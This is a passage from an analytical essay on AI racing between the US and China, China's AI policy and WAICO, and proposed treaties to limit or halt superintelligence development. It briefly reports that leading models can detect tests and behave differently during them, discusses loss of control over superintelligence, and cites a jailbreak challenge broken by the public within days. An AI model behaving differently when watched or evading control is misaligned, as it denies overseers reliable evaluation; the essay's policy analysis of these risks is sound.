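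Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make such accidents more or less likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by Sarah Kreps on how faster progress could make relations between nuclear powers more stable, and one by Miles Brundage that warns of disaster if competition has no limits.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the 2026 article with Rendall, disputed the idea of a decisive advantage. They argued that spies could quickly erase a lead, and that a race would leave less time for safety research and encourage secrecy. If they are right, a race is still dangerous but offers smaller rewards than its supporters expect, so it should be easier to stop. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the winner's advantage is reduced by 30%, the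 cost at which evenly matched states can agree to pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

### What happens when people compete?

Some evidence suggests that competition makes companies take more risks. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that after OpenAI's success with ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. They expect governments to face similar pressure, making national safety standards harder to maintain as each country worries about falling behind. The Trump administration has cited foreign competition as a reason not to regulate AI.

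A government that removes rules to win the race may damage its own defences. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that limits on who can use advanced AI, thresholds for dangerous systems and compliance checks all depend on regulation, and that a race to deregulate could undermine export controls. The American record supports only part of this argument. The US government has avoided burdening its developers while adding detailed reporting rules for companies that supply chips abroad, so a government can loosen one set of rules and tighten another. But it can't enforce a limit on dangerous models unless it can find out what its own companies are building.

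Emery-Xu and colleagues are cautious about the alternatives, and know of no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That is a serious problem for supporters of coordination, because a stag hunt shows only that two states *could* hold back. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider four arrangements potentially workable: non-proliferation, intrusive monitoring, an international monopoly and domination by a single state. But they see no reason to expect a dominant state to show as much restraint as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons.

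War games offer a little evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 study in which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues simulated a race to extremely powerful AI. The players who came second regularly went to war with the leader. The researchers expected a state in that position to feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its independence. This is a reason to give rivals firm promises before anyone gets far ahead. The simulation is much weaker evidence of how likely a war would be, because players know that nobody will die if they attack, and the game's designers decide which moves are possible.

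### Could anyone control the winner's AI?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can make its AI completely safe if it tries hard enough. Max Tegmark rejects that assumption in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people and that developers are unlikely to find out in time if they are racing. Amodei's coalition could therefore beat China and still lose control of the future, because it couldn't control its own AI. Tegmark calls this a suicide race. He would rather countries develop AI tools for particular purposes, which people can control, and set safety standards for their own protection.

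If Tegmark is right, a bigger lead soon stops helping. Suppose that even the greatest possible effort gives a developer only a 30% chance of keeping control. The risk of disaster would then be at least 70%, however far ahead the developer is. Defenders of the entente have to believe that the control problem is solvable and that democracies could solve it in the time their lead would give them.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner believe this, and Tegmark can't prove them wrong. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be very confident either way. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though people might still be able to control it. More worryingly, the best models can now often detect tests, and they sometimes behave differently during them. A developer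 could therefore use its whole lead on safety tests and still have false confidence in the results.

Even if control is possible, a fairly small risk of losing it is enough to make a shared pause better than a race, provided that losing control is much worse than winning is good. The entente supporters' stronger reply to Tegmark is that China may build superintelligence anyway. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a state should race against a racing rival unless doom is completely certain, because even a small chance of controlling the first superintelligence is better than none. Roussel and colleagues get a more hopeful result at high costs because in their model a state that pauses can still win. Tegmark therefore makes a better case for both countries stopping than for what one should do if the other won't.

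Some kinds of safety work make sense in either case. Rendall and colleagues observe that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a government that found a way to control one would have good reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

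*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain a race that doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to head Google, and Wang is the executive who told President Trump that America must win the AI war. They think a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage from its rivals before it could succeed. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

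A rival could begin by spying on the training of a model and secretly interfering with it. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Each state would know that the others could do this, so none would have much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the sequence of threats clear in advance, to avoid misunderstandings, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Besides MAIM, their plan includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

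MAIM is meant to reduce the reward for racing alone in the two payoff tables, without requiring either side to keep a promise. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, when it knows what has happened, but a saboteur would have to act before its rival finished, since afterwards it might be too late. The saboteur would need to recognise the crucial moment in a secret project, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even ordinary tests of AI's abilities are often wrong. A government that attacked too early could start a war over a harmless model.

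The sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and a developer could restart from saved copies of its model. Bombing would be more effective but less believable as a threat, because both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, has set out changes the plan would need before it could deter anyone.

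If MAIM did work, it would also stop the entente from working, because China could sabotage the coalition's project just as America could sabotage China's. A democracy that wanted a decisive lead would have to protect its data centres well enough to remove the threat of sabotage, which would give China a reason to attack before the defences were ready.

Karl Mueller of RAND, who has co-written a commentary on the plan, and David Frelinger propose a more defensive strategy that tries neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. A country that could survive a surprise would have less reason to strike first out of fear. But better defences against China wouldn't protect Americans from an AI that their own developers had failed to control.

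## Is China in the same race, and what does it propose?

Models of an AI race usually assume that both countries have the same goal. If Chinese leaders mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, they would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, and the United States may have more time for safety work than Aschenbrenner or Amodei fears. If they want to be the first to build superintelligence, the United States has much more reason to doubt such a promise.

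### What does Beijing want from AI?

China's five-year plans guide budgets and show officials what their superiors will reward. The 2026–2030 plan, published in March 2026, mentions AI 30 times. According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the planners want China to become self-reliant in chips, computing power, software and data, and then to use AI to raise productivity across industry. They also want researchers to "explore" ways to develop 通用人工智能, which many analysts translate as artificial general intelligence.

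That phrase takes up less than half a sentence, and its meaning is disputed. It can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and a commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that Chinese AI plans have used the phrase since 2017. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks the second translation no longer works, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. Trivium China, in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, also takes the phrase to mean AGI, but reads "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that today's methods are the only way to build it. However, in an essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), which came out three months after the plan, Lu Chuanying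 of Tongji University wrote that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI.

Spending figures suggest that China isn't in an all-out AI race. The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Fudan University cites a Stanford estimate that private investment in AI is about 23 times as high in the United States as in China. But the estimate leaves out state money, and Chinese companies can't freely buy the chips that American companies spend so much on, so the figures are better evidence of what China can do than of what its leaders want.

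Statements by Chinese political and business leaders are consistent with several ambitions for AI. Xi has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts this with the Trump administration's talk of a race that somebody wins. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China wants AI for practical problems, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talk about AGI. Brookings treats those two as exceptions, whereas Qian finds the same goal among other start-ups and state-backed scientists. All of these people have commercial or political interests in what they say. For example, Zhang Peng, who runs the developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), described his route to AGI just before the company offered its shares to the public.

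The AGI that many Chinese researchers describe also differs from the American version. American companies expect AI to write the code for its own successors. Qian finds that Chinese researchers more often imagine a model that controls a robot, predicts the effects of its actions, and learns from the results. Progress would be slower this way because robots have to move through the real world. But the approach suits a country with many factories and too few chips, and Qian suspects that the theory and the shortage have influenced each other. The idea has reached the top of government. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, heard a briefing from Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical and social world.

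Chinese developers are doing some of what American companies call recursive self-improvement, without using the name. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. These are the developers' own claims, and any software company has reason to want AI to write its code. But they show that Beijing's silence about self-improvement doesn't mean nobody in China is attempting it.

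Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it will change everything. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) also calls the story of a shared race misleading. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees, arguing that the party pursues frontier breakthroughs and widespread use together as one policy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

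Jamestown is right that the two aims can support each other, since a better model is also more useful in a factory. But a government can want excellent models without staking the country's future on getting superintelligence first. AGI doesn't appear in the summary of the five-year plan, and the most concrete target officials offered in March was more than 10 trillion yuan of AI-related output by 2030. China is clearly competing for leadership in AI. There is little public evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence, though a secret project wouldn't leave much.

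China's approach showed signs of change in 2026. That year's government work report included the line about AGI and was also the first to mention AI governance. By July, press reports said that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. Export limits would be a bigger change than a phrase in a plan, because they would mean that Beijing had begun to treat its best models as strategic assets. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, worries that if Beijing decided late that it had fallen behind in a decisive race, it might take dangerous steps to catch up. Pooling China's scarce chips for a single project or moving leading researchers into secret work would be much stronger evidence of a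 race than another mention of AGI.

### What does China propose?

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and asks suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes exclusive blocs and attempts to cut others off from the AI supply chain, and supports a new international body under the UN. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, added more practical aims, such as shared infrastructure, common technical standards and systems for testing risks. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

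On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO at a ceremony the UN Secretary-General attended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that the signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia. Brazil, South Africa and Kenya also signed. Iran, Vietnam and six others joined at the end of the month, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members. No major Western democracy has signed, but not all the members are autocracies. Amodei's coalition would need countries like Brazil and Indonesia, which have already signed China's agreement.

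Xi announced part of that offer the day after the signing. Over five years, China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI courses, set up centres with six regional groups, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. A thousand places a year isn't many for the whole developing world, but the promise is definite, while the benefits of joining Amodei's coalition are still hypothetical.

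Magliveras, a professor of international law, describes how WAICO would work (2026). It would deal only with civilian AI, matching countries that need it with suppliers, training officials and engineers, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, rules and standards. Its council would try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present. Two-thirds of all members would have to attend, so with 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 of those 26 could carry a vote. Governments would pay annual contributions, and companies and individuals could donate with the council's approval.

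The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Magliveras worries about what happens if few others follow, because with three members, two could meet and take decisions for an organisation meant to serve the world.

For now, WAICO is mainly a development organisation. Its members have agreed to address AI's risks together, but none of the functions Magliveras lists would let it inspect a data centre or stop a company from training a model. He thinks it could eventually issue binding principles. However, the United States hasn't joined, so WAICO couldn't restrain both leading AI powers.

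### Sovereignty, development and the UN

Chinese officials use "sovereignty" in AI to mean that each government should decide how to run its own systems and data. This position protects Beijing from foreign demands about censorship and surveillance, and it appeals to governments that don't want to depend on American companies. *Pakistan joins sovereign AI initiative* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that organisations from China, Brazil, Malaysia and several other countries launched a white paper in March 2026 that defined "sovereign AI" as national control over AI systems, data and infrastructure. Zhang Peng, whose company can expect to sell more if governments want an alternative to American AI, spoke at the launch.

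The emphasis on development responds to a real imbalance. A commentary on China Diplomacy (2025), a Chinese government site, notes that three economies produce over three-quarters of AI patents, while many poorer countries lack basic computing infrastructure. China is presumably one of the three, so it benefits from the imbalance it criticises.

The UN suits China because developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly and the United States can't exclude China. UN discussions are also unlikely to constrain China soon, since Magliveras sees no prospect that they will lead to a treaty on AI. Yet WAICO is separate from the UN's talks. China could keep praising the UN while strengthening its own position if standards and training move to Shanghai.

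### Human control and domestic rules

In his July speech in Shanghai (*Full text*, Xi 2026), Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He wanted laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often make about American chip controls. He didn't say whether any system would be too dangerous to build. Nor did he say which humans should be in control, so a government could meet his standard with AI that obeyed only the party.

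China already regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some ways. Developers must register certain algorithms with the state, and the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees assessments of chatbots before the public can use them, which gives Beijing a regular chance to stop a release. But the rules deal largely with content, and since 2023 they have required companies to uphold "core socialist values". They also apply to services for the public, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without such an assessment. If a self-improving system escaped control, it might well do so before its developer released it.

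The new five-year plan promises early warnings and emergency responses for AI risks, but the only dangers it names are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". AI Safety in China expects officials to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, rather than pass a comprehensive AI law soon. Some members of China's political elite want the government to do more. Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of a cybersecurity company, warned at the March meetings that AI could escape human control. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for regular emergency drills.

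Chinese companies have made broader promises. Zhipu signed the international safety commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set that December, covering safety tests and transparency. Both sets are voluntary, so the companies largely judge their own compliance. Outsiders can at least test open-weight models, and they found weak safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3. But one model from one developer is little evidence of what Zhipu or DeepSeek does before a release.

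### Safety or advantage?

China has good reasons to want AI to be safe. Its government can't want terrorists to use AI to design a virus, and a party that values control so highly should fear a machine that nobody can control. Chinese experts have also worked on the subject for years, and Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that the two governments need to keep talking because one could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for an attack. But scholars can't commit the army or the companies to anything. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, thinks neither country is likely to make concessions on military AI, even though both may "win the race but lose security".

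A more suspicious view is that China uses safety to get chips and influence. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. By that test, the United States would show good faith on safety by making concessions on chips. The commentary on China Diplomacy openly describes WAICO as both a "strategic move" and a "moral positioning". It also reports a State Department warning that WAICO could export "techno-authoritarian governance".

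Both accounts could be true. Washington has mixed motives too. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said the United States will put its own values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". A request for chips doesn't prove bad faith either, because a country that accepts limits can reasonably ask for something in return. China's behavior when safety requires a sacrifice would be more informative.

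| Test | If safety matters most | If chips and influence matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Talks while US chip controls stay in place | China agrees to useful safety measures anyway | China makes each measure depend on looser controls |
| A leading Chinese model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Regulators delay it until its developer fixes the problem | Regulators check its political content and let it through |
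| A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory | Officials warn other governments and share technical details | Officials keep it secret |
| WAICO's standards | They impose safety duties on Chinese developers too | They mainly make it easier to sell Chinese systems |

Speeches, training places and the ratification of WAICO are weak evidence, because China would want them in either case. Limits on exporting advanced models would also be ambiguous, since Beijing might want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals or keep valuable ones away from the United States. If the reason were safety, Chinese companies would probably face similar limits on releasing those models at home.

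## What would a global agreement contain?

WAICO cannot restrict AI developers, but campaigners and researchers have drafted agreements that would. The mildest would ban only a few uses of AI, while the strictest could stop progress towards superintelligence for decades.

### Five designs

*Red lines* are bans on particular uses or behaviours of AI. In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They gave examples of red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but left the list to governments and scientists. They wanted an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. By July 2026, the call had the support of more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, up from about 200 and 50 at its launch. Supporters include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist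 and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Governments can agree on red lines more easily than they can enforce them. One of the campaign's examples is a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, which it notes all 193 UNESCO members adopted. China is one of those members but still uses AI for surveillance.

A *conditional treaty* would restrict developers only when their models came close to being able to cause a global disaster. A 2025 column in the South China Morning Post urged Xi and Trump to sign one and let a network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, decide which models were unsafe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds a training compute threshold above which public bodies would test each model repeatedly during development and auditors would check the developer's security and management.

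A treaty like this would impose little burden if dangerous AI turned out to be far off. But it would depend on testers recognising a dangerous model in time, which is hard when models can often tell they are being tested. Governments could also disagree about whether a model had met the condition. If skill at cyberattacks counts, Anthropic's Mythos Preview may have met it in April 2026.

An *agency* could set limits without waiting for evidence that a particular model was dangerous. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute and talks on an agency to enforce it. Under a related plan, *Taking control* (2023), only one secure multinational consortium could work above the limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence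 and describes such an agency in more detail. The agency's 15-seat council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and could order a surprise inspection by majority vote, so neither the United States nor China could veto an inspection of its own data centres.

A *joint project* would build advanced AI itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, an organisation that governments created to run communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would also need the support of two-thirds of the founders. Every founder could use switches that shut down the data centres.

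China could join Forethought's project only as an ordinary member, because the plan assumes that Washington wouldn't accept China as a founder. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It looks more like Amodei's coalition, with stronger checks on the United States, than like an agreement between rivals.

A *halt* would stop work on superintelligence everywhere. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), some 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a halt until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. The statement was not binding and left open how a ban would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) tried to work that out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of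 Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft of 15 articles for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Design | What it limits | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Particular uses and behaviours | Governments, with scientific advice | Never, in principle |
| Conditional treaty | Models close to causing a global disaster | AI safety institutes | Applies only while a model counts as unsafe |
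| Agency | Training above a compute limit | A 15-seat council, by majority | When the agency raises the limit |
| Joint project | Frontier training outside the project | Its members, with 52% of votes for the US | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
| Halt | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The US and China, each with a veto | When both agree that it is safe to go on |

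### The attempt to control the atom

The idea of giving the most dangerous work to an international body dates from 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on how to control atomic energy, and David Lilienthal led its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They concluded that inspectors couldn't enforce a simple ban, because the same mines and plants could supply both power stations and bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants. If a country seized a plant or opened a secret mine, everyone else would have a clear warning well before that country had bombs.

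President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and to keep the veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

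Neither country would make the first concession. Baruch's terms required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and the Soviet terms required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check anything. A better draft might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and his spies had obtained much of the American design. Rendall and colleagues think proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles.

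The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, had a more modest aim. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The treaty now has about 190 members. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The NPT is partly responsible for this record, as are American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs.

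An AI agreement could copy several features of nuclear arms control. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are hard to make and have both peaceful and dangerous uses, so members could offer supervised access to them in return for restraint. Rivals have also accepted numerical limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the main naval powers agreed in a 1922 treaty to scrap dozens of warships.

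Other differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability shrinks by two-thirds every year, while the material needed for a bomb does not. A ban on superintelligence might fail for good the first time someone broke it, whereas the NPT survived the arrival of four more nuclear states. The evidence that superintelligence would be a disaster is also much less direct than the evidence Hiroshima gave of what an atomic bomb could do. And companies expect to make a lot of money from the AI they build on the way to superintelligence.

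*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its makers too. That should make cheating on an agreement less tempting, at least to leaders who believe it.

### What MIRI's draft would ban

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare that it considered itself bound, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would make decisions when both agreed. A technical body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and update the limits, subject to a veto by either country. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an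 emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The two-member council replaces the 15-seat council of the earlier treaty draft. The United States and China would probably find it easier to accept, but it would be much weaker against them. Surprise inspections would need the consent of the whole Council, so each country could block inspections of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Baruch got no agreement when he refused to let the great powers keep a veto, whereas MIRI's draft gives them one, so they might sign it and then be unable to enforce it against each other.

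The limits on training are as follows:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| More than 10²³ on further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

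Within 120 days, owners would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. They can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations (10²² ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 630,000 seconds) and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster would need even longer to train a banned model.

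A fixed limit would weaken as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after five years a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would take 243 times as many today (3⁵). A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggested that the compute needed to match existing models might be falling 60-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would lose most of its effect within a year or two.

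For this reason, the draft also restricts research. Governments would ban or monitor work that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. American courts have never settled whether that violates freedom of speech. Restricting AI research would affect many more people than nuclear secrecy does, since about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences.

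The draft may already be out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much on their own to advance superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a large share of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has already begun, an agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to restrict some models that companies already use every day.

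MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept all this at once. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and negotiate limits only after that.

### The cost of a halt

People could keep using existing AI services such as ChatGPT. Developers could still build specialised systems to diagnose disease, discover drugs or drive cars, and the technical body could let them exceed the compute limit for these purposes. But much of the progress Amodei hopes for in medicine and economic growth would come from general-purpose AI better than today's, which a halt might delay for decades.

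Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. That is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that a halt is the best response. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a similar criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind the earlier treaty draft. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be deadly, but says far less about why a treaty is the best remedy or why governments must adopt it now. Someone who thought the danger smaller, or expected researchers to solve the control problem in a few years, could reasonably prefer a conditional treaty or a short pause.

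### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both halted, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members of an agreement would therefore refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. MIRI also suggests banning imports of outsiders' AI services. Members would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer members would get technical help.

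These measures could work well against most countries, because a group that included the United States, China and their close partners would control nearly all production of advanced chips. They would work much less well against China, which is building its own chip industry. A post by eva b on the forum LessWrong describes a plan in which middle powers would start the agreement and use trade restrictions to press the superpowers to join. For example, the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines. But restricting trade with the world's two largest economies at once would be very expensive for middle powers, and either superpower could retaliate.

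If sanctions failed, MIRI's draft would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment behind a project to build superintelligence. They could do so only as a last resort and would have to explain the attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review each attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments would attack such projects anyway, so it is better to have rules. But the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that never signed could therefore face an attack for training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. A government with other reasons to attack a rival could also use the agreement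 as an excuse.

Force would be least useful against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Both of those countries have them, and either could veto a Council ruling against itself. Each would have to deter the other by threatening sabotage, which raises the same doubts as the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

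### Who would control the controllers?

A halt would give governments new powers to track researchers, monitor data centres and keep technical findings secret. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This argument is strong if somebody could control a superintelligence, but they doubt that anyone could with today's methods, so they have to justify the new powers mainly by the danger of extinction.

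The division of power between countries is a more immediate problem. The United States and China could amend the agreement without the consent of any other member. Brazil or India could make recommendations, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt them. China has promised equal rights in AI to the countries it courts through WAICO, and it would have trouble explaining this arrangement to them. A larger council would be fairer, but it would give the two countries that have to stop building less control over the terms.

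### When could a halt end?

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI safety, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can prevent misuse and proliferation. They also want a globally monitored project to carry out any further development. Their draft does not specify the exact conditions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for a model in earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly set rules for members leaving early.

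Finke compares possible conditions by how accurately they would show that AI had become safe to develop, and how easily governments could verify that they had been met. The most accurate condition is also among the hardest to verify:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers can spend the time preparing to race again |
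| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Safe use of today's models doesn't show that stronger ones would be safe |
| Governments create a global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is essential could block it |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed on what counts as ready |

Technical tests can also give false confidence. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that drew out harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days.

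Finke therefore recommends starting the halt before anyone has settled how to end it. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for ending it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. This would reassure countries that fear a permanent ban, but a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every condition and wait for the halt to end.

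A member might also want to leave early. Finke would require four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If an outsider started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Their terms would do more to prevent a new race, but a great power that had decided to leave would have little reason to obey them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after deciding it needed missile defences, and Russia could not stop it.

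## Could compliance with an agreement be checked?

Secret cheating would be worse than leaving an agreement openly, because the other side would get no warning. It would be especially dangerous if a few months of hidden work could produce a decisive lead. Each side would therefore want evidence about where the other's AI chips are, what they are being used for, which models it has, and what its researchers are working on.

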